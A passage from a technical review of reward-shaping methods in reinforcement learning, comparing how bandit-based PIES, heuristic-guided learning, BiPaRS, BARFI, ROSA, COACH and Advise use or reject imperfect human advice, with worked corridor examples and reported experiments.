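The weight w stays fixed even as the draws become more certain. Weights of 0.4 to 0.8 worked best in the tests. With 0.2 there was too little difference between states, and with 1 the random rewards could outweigh the task reward. The share of visited states that the program stores also matters. Storing all of them made it overconfident, and storing 1% slowed learning.

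The extra reward isn't potential-based, and Bahrpeyma lists the method among those with no guarantee. With w = 0.6, an agent earns about 0.6 each time it visits a state that nearly always leads to success, well above the corridor's threshold for circling. An agent that circled until time ran out would record a failure and lower that reward, but nobody has proved that this correction is always enough. A designer could include a person's advice by crediting the recommended states with a few imaginary successes at the start, though Ma and colleagues did not test this.

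### Trying the advice out

Neither of these methods measures whether the advice helps the agent earn more task reward. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats the choice between following the advice and ignoring it as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown payouts. Before each episode, the agent chooses between the Q arm, which follows the values it has learned from the task reward, and the Φ arm, which follows the values it has learned from the advice. The episode's return is the payout.

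Standard bandit algorithms assume that each arm's average reward stays the same, but here both arms are still learning. Mediocre advice may help from the first episode, while the Q arm starts badly but would eventually do better. An algorithm that mostly picks the arm with the best record so far may keep following the advice and give the Q arm too few episodes to improve.

Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules:

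- **LPIES** (lazy PIES) picks either arm with equal probability until the Φ arm's average return falls below the Q arm's. It then drops the advice permanently.
- **RPIES** (racing PIES) also picks with equal probability, but it drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate of the Φ arm's future return is below a pessimistic estimate for the Q arm.
- **UPIES** (upper confidence bound PIES) never drops an arm. It picks the one with the higher optimistic estimate, which includes a bonus for arms it has tried less often.

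RPIES makes its optimistic estimate by using a small neural network to fit a curve to an arm's past returns and extend it over the remaining episodes. The network's weights can't be negative, so the curve can't slope downwards. RPIES then averages the forecast returns and adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of times the agent has used the arm and δ is the accepted chance of error. The pessimistic estimate is the average past return minus the same margin, because an arm that never gets worse should do at least as well in future.

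With returns scaled from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance of error, the margin after 50 episodes on an arm is 0.19. RPIES would then drop the advice only if the Q arm's past average were at least 0.38 higher than the Φ arm's forecast.

These estimates assume that an arm's expected return never falls and doesn't depend on how often the agent uses the other arm. If both assumptions hold, an earlier theorem shows that the best plan is to use the same arm in every episode. But the second assumption conflicts with the method's purpose, which is to speed up learning by using advice to give the Q arm useful experience. The margins also assume that the forecasts are independent, although each new network trains on mostly the same returns as the last.

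The guarantee is therefore modest. LPIES and RPIES never drop the Q arm, so once they have dropped bad advice, the agent is an ordinary learner and can find the best policy. The support for UPIES comes from experiments.

The main test was a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a cost of 0.1 per step. Satsangi and Behboudian tried three kinds of advice:

- **Good advice** rewarded steps towards the goal, and all three rules learned faster than an agent with no advice.
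- **Adversarial advice** rewarded steps away from the goal. LPIES dropped it from the start. The other two were slightly distracted but soon recovered, although the results for RPIES varied widely.
- **Friendly but suboptimal advice** led to a nearby exit worth only 5. UPIES found the best policy almost as quickly as the unadvised agent, and RPIES took longer. A standard bandit algorithm kept following the advice.

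They report no result for LPIES with the third kind of advice, which is probably the hardest for it. An episode that runs to the 2,000-step limit gives the Q arm a return of −200, whereas the nearby exit returns about 3 after step penalties. For each such failure, the Q arm needs more than two trips to the real goal, which return about 96 each, to bring its average back above the Φ arm's. When the advice is good, the risk is instead that one unlucky episode makes LPIES drop it permanently.

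In pole balancing, the advice was a reward of 0.1 for copying a nearly fully trained agent. All three rules again beat the unadvised agent, and the agent using UPIES learned by far the fastest because it chose the advice more often. UPIES was the only rule tested on Pong, where it also sped up learning. None of these experiments included PIES with a well-chosen schedule, so they don't show how much the agent loses by having to test the advice for itself.

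### Relying on advice for the distant future

Advice can also stand in for the part of the future that the agent hasn't learned to predict. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic, h(s), which is a guess at the best return obtainable from each state. They change both the reward and the discount:

- new reward = R + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
- new discount = λγ

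At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and uses the heuristic to estimate the value of everything after that. At λ = 1, it ignores the heuristic and solves the original task. The user raises λ during training, so the weight on the advice, 1 − λ, falls as the agent learns to look further ahead.

With the correct guesses h(A) = 0.9, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0, the corridor agent needs no long-term learning at λ = 0. Stepping right from B earns 1, and stepping left earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These are the true action values, and the agent has them after trying each action once. If the same guesses are used as a potential, the agent can also detect a mistake immediately, but it still learns with the full discount.

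Suppose the person wrongly sets h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 0. At λ = 0, stepping left earns 1.8 and the agent circles. It stops circling once λ passes about 0.61, well before the advice is completely removed.

Cheng and colleagues proved that a policy's shortfall on the original task is the sum of two parts. The regret comes from not having fully solved the shortened problem, and the bias comes from solving that problem instead of the real one. A lower λ makes the regret easier to remove but can increase the bias. If the heuristic is within ε of the true best return in every state, apart from a constant added to all of them, then

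bias ≤ [(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²]ε

This bound can be very loose. If the person swaps the two values and sets h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0.9, then ε is 0.1 and the bound at λ = 0 is 10, although no policy in the corridor can fall short by more than 1. The actual bias is zero, because stepping right from B earns 1 and stepping left earns only 0.9.

A more useful result applies to "improvable" heuristics. A heuristic is improvable if every state has an action for which R + γh(s′), averaged over the possible next states, is at least h(s). The return that an actual policy earns from each state meets this condition, even if the policy is poor. For improvable heuristics, the bias depends only on how much the heuristic underestimates the states that the best policy visits. The guess h(A) = 2 isn't improvable, because the only step from A leads to B and is worth 0. A person who guesses low is therefore safer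 to follow than one who predicts rewards that no policy can earn.

The order in which a heuristic ranks states can matter more than the quality of the policy it comes from. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a chain of ten states, using the values of a random policy and of a short-sighted policy as heuristics. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell across the states in the same pattern as the best returns. With those values, the agent found the best policy even when λ was 0.5 or lower. With the short-sighted policy's values, it did not find the best policy at λ = 0.5.

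They also tested a simulated robot arm that lost a point for every step until it reached a target, and the heuristic was based mainly on distance. Guided agents learned much faster than unadvised agents or agents with potential-based shaping, both of which struggled. On four other simulated robots, with heuristics learned from earlier data, guidance usually helped, but the gain was small on one robot, and on another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which they attribute partly to the learning algorithm's sensitivity to the scale of rewards.

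Cheng and colleagues tuned the starting λ and how fast it rose for each task. On one robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and values above 0.98 made performance worse. Because λ stayed below 1, the agent's final policy still relied partly on the heuristic, and the guarantee of zero bias at λ = 1 didn't apply to it.

### What the user has to know beforehand

| Method | What the user has to supply |
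|---|---|
| Declining weight | How long the advice will stay useful |
| Belief reward shaping | A range of possible rewards that includes the true one, and how many observations the guess is worth |
| Beta success rates | What counts as success, a fixed weight, and how many states to store |
| Bandit-based PIES | For RPIES and UPIES, the range of possible returns and the number of episodes; for LPIES, neither |
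| Heuristic-guided learning | A guess at the long-run return from each state, a starting λ, and how fast to raise it |

Of the methods that use a person's advice, only bandit-based PIES doesn't require the user to judge in advance how good the advice is or how long the agent should use it. However, the agent has to spend episodes on advice that may be bad. It also has to accept or reject the advice as a whole, even if the person is right about the first half of a route and wrong about the second. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest applying UPIES separately to each state and action, but they haven't tested this.

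## Learning the weight from the task reward

Bandit-based PIES has to accept or reject advice as a whole. When a person is right about only half of a route, the agent needs a weight that is high in that half and low in the other. Nobody could set that weight by hand for every state of a large task. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learns it by measuring how changes in the weight affect the task reward.

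### Two levels of learning

In their method, BiPaRS (short for bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping), the agent trains on the shaped reward

R(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a)

A small neural network outputs the advice weight z, which can differ for each state and action. A positive weight keeps the advice, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight rewards the agent for doing the opposite. If several people give advice, each person's advice gets its own weight. An earlier method also learned a weight for each source of advice but made the weights add up to 1, so it could not reject all the sources at once.

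Training alternates between two levels:

1. At the inner level, the agent acts and updates its policy to earn more shaped reward.
2. At the outer level, the updated policy acts again, and the program counts only the task reward. It then changes z in the direction that would have led to a policy with a higher task return.

An agent that collects advice reward forever and never does its task therefore scores nothing at the outer level. The method needs extra experience, because each round uses one batch of steps to train the policy and another to test it.

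To change z, the program needs a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the effect that each parameter has on the result. Call the parameters of the weight network ω and those of the policy θ. Hu and colleagues prove that the outer gradient is

∇_ω J = average of [∇_ω log π(s, a) × Q(s, a)]

Here J is the expected task return, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the action value under the task reward alone. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits. In words, a change in the weights is good if it makes actions with a high task value more likely.

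The difficult part is ∇_ω log π, the effect of the weights on the policy. The weights affect the policy only through training, so they don't appear in its formula.

### One update by hand

In a simple example, a task has one step and two actions. The right action earns a task reward of 1 and the wrong action earns 0. The person's advice is bad and gives an advice reward of 1 for the wrong action. A single number θ sets the probability of the right action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at 0, so both actions are equally likely. The weight z and the policy's learning rate are both 1.

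At the inner level, the expected shaped reward is p + (1 − p)z. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − z), so the update gives

θ′ = 0 + 0.25(1 − z)

With z at 1, θ′ is 0. The bad advice exactly cancels the task reward, and the agent learns nothing.

At the outer level, a small increase in z would have lowered θ′ by a quarter as much. A small increase in θ′ raises the expected task reward, also by a quarter as much. The outer gradient is therefore

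0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625

and the program lowers z. With an outer learning rate of 1, z drops to 0.9375, and the agent starts to favour the right action.

The gradient stays negative as long as the agent sometimes takes each action, so z keeps falling past 0. A negative z reverses the advice and makes it useful, because the wrong action now carries a penalty. At z = −1, when the agent is equally likely to take either action, the push towards the right action is 0.5, twice as strong as with no advice.

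How far z falls depends on how fast it changes relative to the policy, because the gradient shrinks as the agent settles on the right action. In the same calculation with an outer learning rate of 1, z levels off near 0. With a rate of 4, it turns negative at the fifth update and levels off near −1.

### Three estimates of the outer gradient

The hand calculation follows the effect of z through one policy update. Hu and colleagues call this meta-gradient learning. For a batch of N steps, the estimate is

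∇_ω θ′ ≈ α Σᵢ gᵢ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ∇_ω z(sₜ, aₜ)

where α is the policy's learning rate, gᵢ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the action in step i more likely, and the second sum runs over the steps that followed. If the policy has n parameters and the weight network has m, a direct calculation takes time proportional to N × n × m. Doing the multiplications in a different order reduces this to N × (n + m).

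This estimate leaves out the effect of the weights on all the earlier updates. Incremental meta-gradient learning carries that effect forward:

new ∇_ω θ = (I + α Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ ∇_θ gᵢ) × old ∇_ω θ + the meta-gradient estimate

Here I is the identity matrix and Q̃ᵢ is the action value under the shaped reward. In the two-action example, the second update starts from θ = 0 again and adds −0.25 to the −0.25 from the first, so the outer gradient doubles to about −0.125. The bracket contains second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with N × n³, or a billion operations per step for a policy with only 1,000 parameters. On Humanoid, the simulated robot with the most sensor readings, Hu and colleagues used a smaller policy network and dropped the second-derivative term.

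Explicit mapping, the estimate that takes the least computation, gives the weights to the policy network as an additional input. The policy's formula then contains z, so the program can calculate the effect of z directly, with computation proportional to m alone. The estimate is accurate only if the network has learned how its choices should vary with the weights. That may be hard to learn because each state comes with only one set of weights in any one round.

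### When the outer gradient vanishes

If the task reward for both actions is instead 0 and the bad advice is unchanged, the expected task reward is 0 under every policy. The outer gradient is then 0 × (−0.25) = 0, so z stays at 1. The inner level still trains on the advice, and θ falls by 0.25 at the first update. The agent learns to follow the bad advice, and the outer level does not correct it.

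Any sparse-reward task is like this until the agent first reaches the goal. The method can distinguish good advice from bad only once some behaviour earns more task reward than the rest, but designers often want advice to get the agent to that point.

The gradient can also become very small after the agent has found the reward. If the task reward is 1 again but earlier training has raised the probability of the wrong action to 99%, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 instead of 0.25. The outer gradient is multiplied by this factor twice, so it is about −0.0001, more than 600 times weaker than at a probability of 50%. If bad advice starts with a high weight, its effect can therefore become hard to undo before the outer level has had time to lower the weight.

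*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem that arises when the inner level trains the policy to its optimum. In the corridor with an advice reward of 0.5 for entering B, circling is the best policy whenever z is above about 0.42. A fully trained agent circles at both z = 1 and z = 0.9, so lowering z slightly doesn't change the task reward. The outer gradient is therefore zero, even though lowering z below about 0.42 would stop the circling.

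They recommend making the policy change smoothly with the reward, either by penalizing large policy parameters or by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices random (an entropy bonus). In the two-action example, an entropy bonus of strength 1 makes the optimal probability of the right action 1/(1 + e^(z − 1)). This is 26.9% at z = 2 and 28.9% at z = 1.9, so the outer level can detect the improvement. Without the bonus, it is 0% at both values.

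This reward can be too strong or too weak. At strength 1, the agent takes the right action only 73% of the time even when z is 0. At strength 0.1, it almost always takes the right action when z is 0, but does so only about 0.005% of the time when z is 2, where the gradient is again close to zero. Neither remedy helps if every policy earns the same task reward.

### Pole balancing with good, bad and mixed advice

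Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged each result over 20 runs of 1.2 million steps. The weights started at 1. They compared BiPaRS with adding the advice directly to the reward and with Harutyunyan and colleagues' dynamic potential-based advice.

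The good advice was a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In a version with only two possible pushes, PPO alone learned to keep the pole up for 170 steps, and with any of the shaping methods it reached almost 200. When the agent could choose the exact force, advice made little difference, though the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental form. Learning the weight wasn't necessary here, since simply adding the advice worked too.

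The bad advice was a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole's lean got smaller. Agents that received it as plain extra reward, or through dynamic potential-based advice, did poorly throughout. When the agent chose the exact force, the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without advice, and explicit mapping reached 130. When the agent chose between two pushes, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO without advice. The average weights became negative, as in the hand calculation. New agents that Hu and colleagues trained with these learned weights already in place ended with better policies than PPO alone.

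However, Hu and colleagues set the weights' learning rate 50 times higher for the bad advice than for the good advice, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. In the two-action example, the outer learning rate determines whether the program discards the bad advice or reverses it. A user who doesn't know whether the advice is good wouldn't know which rate to choose, which is much the same problem as choosing C in PIES.

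They used the faster rate again for random advice, with rewards from −1 to 1. BiPaRS did better than the other ways of using this advice. But with two pushes, all three versions did worse than PPO without advice, reaching only 150 steps compared with 170.

The advice was either good in every state or bad in every state, so the weight did not need to vary by state. When Hu and colleagues replaced the weight network with a single number, the agent learned faster and better than with any other method, for both kinds of advice. This is plausible because every step provides evidence about the same number.

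They then made the advice good when the pole leaned right and bad when it leaned left. The state-dependent weights worked best in this case, and the single weight did worse than before. A designer should therefore probably begin with a single weight, unless there is reason to think the person knows some parts of the task better than others.

### Robots told to save effort

Hu and colleagues also trained five simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) with an advice reward of

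f = w × (0.25 − average torque)

where torque is the turning force at the joints and w brings the advice to the same scale as the task reward. The advice favours gentle movements and tends to conflict with the task. Earlier researchers had used the same limit on torque as a safety constraint, but here it was only a test of whether the agent could overrule unhelpful advice. The weights could range from −1 to 1, and each result was an average of ten runs.

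On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both meta-gradient methods did far better than the alternatives. The robot's average torque fell at first and then rose again, as though the agent had followed the advice at first and then stopped when gentle movements produced too little reward. Torque also rose on Walker2d, and on Swimmer and HalfCheetah it fell more slowly than with the other methods.

The alternatives that Hu and colleagues describe all used the torque limit to some extent. The results therefore show that a learned weight is better than fully obeying this advice, but not how much the agent lost by having to discover that the advice was unhelpful.

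### Learning more than the weight

Gupta and colleagues let the outer level adjust the whole reward. In their method, BARFI, the agent trains on

a(s, a) + b(s)R(s, a) + z(s)f(s, a)

where a is an extra reward that the program invents, b is a weight on the task reward, and z is the weight on the advice. The program can learn the discount factor too, and the outer level maximizes

task return − λ × discount

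The second term addresses a weakness in using task return alone. Many choices of z, including 0, can lead to the same final policy, so the final return can't distinguish the one that makes learning easiest. An agent with a low discount can do well only if the reward shows immediately which action is right. In the corridor, the extreme case would be a discount of 0, with a reward of 1 for stepping right from B and 0.81 for stepping left. The agent could then choose correctly without looking ahead.

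BARFI also calculates the outer gradient differently. Instead of following the weights through individual updates, it assumes that the inner level has finished training, so that the policy's own gradient is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to make its gradient zero again:

∇_ω θ = −H⁻¹A

H measures how the policy's gradient changes with the policy, and A how it changes with the reward. Suppose the two-action example includes a penalty of (k/2)θ² on the policy's parameter. At z = 1, H is −k and A is −0.25, so the outer gradient is

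0.25 × (−0.25/k) = −0.0625/k

With k = 1, this equals the result from a single update. With k = 0.25, it is −0.25, because the calculation includes the effect of z on all of training. Without the penalty, H is 0 and has no inverse, which is another reason the method needs the penalty.

Inverting H exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a short series. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They also stop each round of inner training after a fixed number of updates, 15 in most of their tests, so in practice the policy's gradient isn't exactly zero.

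The experiments compared BARFI with adding the advice directly to the task reward and with using the advice as a potential function. In cart-pole, where a perfect score was 500, the good advice gave 5 for copying a hand-tuned controller and −1 for deviating from it. The bad advice reversed both signs. In the hill-climbing task, where the car earned 1 for reaching the top, the good advice rewarded pushing in the direction of motion, and the partly good advice rewarded speed.

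| Method | Cart-pole, good advice | Cart-pole, bad advice | Hill car, good advice | Hill car, partly good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Advice added to the reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Advice used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every column, though on cart-pole it scored slightly below plain addition when the advice was good.

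BARFI learned to reject misleading advice in two tests on a grid. In the first, the agent received 100 for reaching the goal and an advice reward of 50 for entering the centre. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent learned to loop around the centre, while BARFI learned a weight that penalized going there. In the second, the advice was right near the goal but wrong near the start, where it rewarded staying put. BARFI learned to cancel the advice near the start.

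Gupta and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah with its usual penalty for torque and with one four times as large. All the methods learned with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and a variant of it made progress with the larger one. BARFI takes a lot of tuning because the user has to set separate learning rates for the policy, the reward and the discount, along with the penalties and the length of inner training. The experiments took 15 to 16 years of processor time in total.

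### Why the potentials scored so badly

Several results in the last row of the table are weaker evidence against potential-based shaping than they look, because they have a simpler explanation. The cart-pole advice was about actions, and Gupta and colleagues used it directly as f in the formula γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a). With a discount of 0.99, an agent that always copies the good controller then gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step.

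Gupta and colleagues left out Wiewiora and colleagues' correction, which adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action. This explains both the low score with good advice and the perfect score with bad advice. Reversing the signs turned the penalty for copying the good controller into a reward. The good advice for the hill car was also about actions and went through the same uncorrected formula.

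Speed, by contrast, depends only on the state and is a valid potential for the hill car. The learning algorithm probably caused its failure. Gupta and colleagues prove that a state potential doesn't change the average update of a policy-gradient method that learns from complete returns, such as REINFORCE, because the −Φ(s) left after the other terms cancel is the same for every action. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, speed did work as a potential for DQN, which updates its estimates during the episode.

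The potential does change how much the updates vary. In the two-action task without advice, the policy's update is 0.5 after the right action and 0 after the wrong one, so it averages 0.25. Three potentials for the starting state give:

| Φ | Update after right action | Update after wrong action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
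| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

A potential close to the agent's current return removes the noise, but one that is far too high adds a lot more. Gupta and colleagues point out that even the best achievable return, which is the ideal potential in theory, can be too high while the agent still performs badly.

### Learned weights and the best policy

A designer might hope to get the benefits of both approaches by turning the advice into a potential and learning a weight for it. But as with a fading weight, the guarantee is lost if the weight multiplies the finished shaping reward. Take the corridor with Φ(B) = 0.5 and the other potentials at 0, and suppose the program has learned z(A) = 1 and z(B) = 0.2. The step from A to B adds 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, but leaving B subtracts only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two routes from A return:

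- circling forever: (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.81) = 1.89
- going to the goal: 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.26

The agent circles again, although the person's advice was true and the designer started with a correct potential.

As with a fading weight, the remedy is to put the weight inside the potential. Circling then returns 0 and going to the goal returns 0.9, as they would without advice.

But this repair removes most of the signal the outer level learns from. If the best policy is the same for every z, a fully trained agent earns the same task reward for every z, so the outer gradient is zero. For a learner that uses complete returns, Gupta and colleagues' proof means that even a single update gives no signal on average, because no state potential changes the expected update. The weight can still affect how fast some agents learn, so a program would have to judge it by that effect. BiPaRS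 gets a much stronger signal because its weights can change which policy is best, but this also means a badly chosen weight can make the agent circle.

Bahrpeyma therefore groups BiPaRS and BARFI with methods that choose the extra reward by measured return but are not proven to preserve the best policy. This group also includes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of several extra rewards to suit the student's current ability. Choosing by return should steer the agent away from harmful advice when the harm is detectable at the outer level, but it offers no guarantee when the outer gradient vanishes.

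The more recent *ARMS* (2026) has the same limitation. It learns extra rewards for groups of agents in sparse-reward tasks, using one shared set of parameters to compute each agent's extra reward from what that agent observes and does. The paper acknowledges that such shaping may change the policy the agents learn.

### A second agent that pays and takes back

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, do combine a learned shaping reward with a proof that the best policy stays the same. Their method, ROSA, has two agents. The Controller does the task, and the Shaper watches and chooses a number, cₜ, at each step. The Controller's extra reward is

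F = cₜ − cₜ₋₁/γ

This has the same form as look-back advice, with the Shaper's number in place of the person's. In the corridor, suppose the Shaper chooses 0.5 whenever the Controller steps from A to B, and 0 otherwise. The Controller gains 0.5 on that step and loses 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 on the next. After discounting, the loss is exactly 0.5, so a lap earns nothing.

The Shaper also decides in which states to switch the extra reward on. It receives a penalty each time, which discourages it from intervening where that makes no difference. Its number has to be 0 at the moments of switching, or part of the extra reward would not cancel out. The Shaper's own reward is what the Controller receives, minus the switching penalties, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches a state it has rarely visited. Since the extra rewards cancel out over time, the Shaper can't do well just by making them larger, and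 has to lead the Controller to task reward or to rarely visited states.

Mguni and colleagues also prove that, after enough training, the Controller earns at least as much task reward as it would alone. This doesn't show that the Shaper speeds up learning, because the result would also hold if the Controller found the best policy both with and without the Shaper.

The evidence for this is experimental. In a maze with an easily reached exit worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Controller at first went to both. The Shaper then learned to place its rewards along the path to the better exit, and the Controller switched to it. In another maze, a large area contained no task reward. An agent with a plain novelty bonus kept exploring that area, while ROSA learned to ignore it.

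ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on cart-pole and the Atari game Gravitar, and matched the best one on Solaris and Super Mario. Mguni and colleagues could compare it with BiPaRS only on cart-pole, because BiPaRS needs someone to supply an advice reward and the other three tasks had none.

ROSA still has a setting to tune, the switching cost. In a test on a 25-by-25 grid, ROSA worked well only when this cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1, and the best value differs from task to task. The Shaper also creates its rewards without human advice. A designer could perhaps start it off with a person's preferences, but Mguni and colleagues did not try this.

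## Finding and limiting the damage from imperfect advice

A learned weight can turn down bad advice only after the agent has found some task reward. A potential protects the best policy, but not the time it takes to learn it. With either method, the designer still has to notice when advice does harm, and the signs depend on what is wrong with the advice:

| What is wrong | Example in the corridor | Sign in training |
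|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | "A is better than B" | The agent earns less task reward than an unadvised one, and a learned weight drifts down to 0 or below |
| Right in some states only | Good advice in the first half of a longer corridor, bad advice in the second | The agent quickly gets as far as the same place each time and stalls there |
| Inconsistent | Praise for stepping right from B on some visits, blame on others | Predicted feedback stays near 0, and results differ widely between runs |
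| Sparse | One comment every hundred steps | The learning curve looks like the unadvised agent's |
| Badly scaled | A reward of 0.5 for each entry to B | The shaping reward climbs while the task reward stays flat or, if the scale is too small, nothing changes |
| Relative to the agent's present skill | Praise for stepping right from B at first, none once the agent always does it | Praise for the same action shrinks as the agent improves, and the agent may drop what it had learned |

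Several faults in advice look alike. Advice that is too rare or too weak leaves the learning curve unchanged, and advice that points in the wrong direction or is scaled too high can reduce the task reward to zero.

People's feedback also tends to be skewed towards praise, as *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found. In tasks that end at a goal, this creates "positive circuits", which are loops with a net positive reward. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for every step right and −0.5 for turning back at B. Going to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8, including the task reward. Circling forever returns (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)/0.19 = 2.89, so the agent circles even though the trainer judged every step correctly. If the trainer gave −1 for turning back, circling would return only 0.53. Knox and Stone found that it helps to have the agent value mainly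 immediate feedback, as TAMER does, or to continue the task after the agent reaches the goal.

### Praise that depends on how good the agent already is

TAMER and similar methods assume that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how well the agent is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50.

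In fact, a script controlled the dog. In the first two episodes it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that episode:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
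| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse, and blame from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the action value under the same policy.

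People's scores don't match the advantage exactly. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it always does, so the advantage of that step is 0, yet people gave it a clearly negative score. They were probably also comparing the dog's path with the route they wanted it to take.

### Why an advantage can't serve as a fixed reward

Suppose an agent can leave a room by three routes, with returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. While the agent nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so taking it deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best route, the middle one's advantage drops to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and taking it deserves blame. Over the same period, the best route's advantage falls from 0.19 to 0.

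A reward function gives the same number for the same action in the same state throughout training. If a program treats the trainer's scores as a reward function, it may store a 0.09 that the trainer gave the middle route early in training and a 0 that the trainer gave the best route later. It then prefers the middle route until the trainer corrects it.

The problem comes from mixing scores from different stages. An action's advantage equals the task reward plus γV(next state) − V(current state), averaged over the possible next states. This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so a complete set of exact advantages for any single policy would be a safe reward, but no trainer scores every action at one moment.

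MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After they gave it one reward for staying still, it drove forward. One reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the agent's predicted reward for staying still.

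### How COACH uses the feedback

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the place of the critic. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + αf∇_θ log π(s, a)

Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose the probability of an action is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), θ starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 1. Praise of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 62%. Weaker praise of 0.2 then raises it to 64%, whereas TAMER would lower its rating of the action from 1 towards 0.2.

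The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH credited each signal to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave decreasing credit to the actions before that. For signals of 1 and −1, the credit shrank by 5% per step, so an action one second earlier got about a fifth as much. For a signal of 4, it shrank by only 0.01% per step, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence. The delay has to suit the trainer and the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a delay of just over a second worked.

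With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built up from separately taught parts. The trainer was one of the researchers, so novices might get worse results. COACH used no task reward in these tests, although MacGlashan and colleagues expect adding one to be straightforward.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it leaves out the discount factor. In their example, one direction gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 4 and then 10. The first is better when the discount factor is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were always 1. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges if the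 trainer reports the task reward, the advantage, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one.

The proof for the last kind of feedback assumes that the agent can keep earning 1 forever, which isn't true if the episode ends at the goal. In the corridor, going straight to the goal would earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while circling would earn 1/0.19 = 5.26, because every step from A to B is correct and earns 1. E-COACH did well with this feedback on a ten-by-ten grid, but a designer shouldn't rely on the proof for tasks that end.

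### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, argue that feedback shouldn't become a reward at all. Their method, Advise, treats a label of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. The designer supplies one number, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

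C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 80%, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. With C = 0.5, the result is always 50%, so the labels have no effect.

If each state has only one best action, labels on the other actions count too. The probability of choosing action a is then proportional to

C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Advise multiplies this by the probability that the action is best according to the task reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

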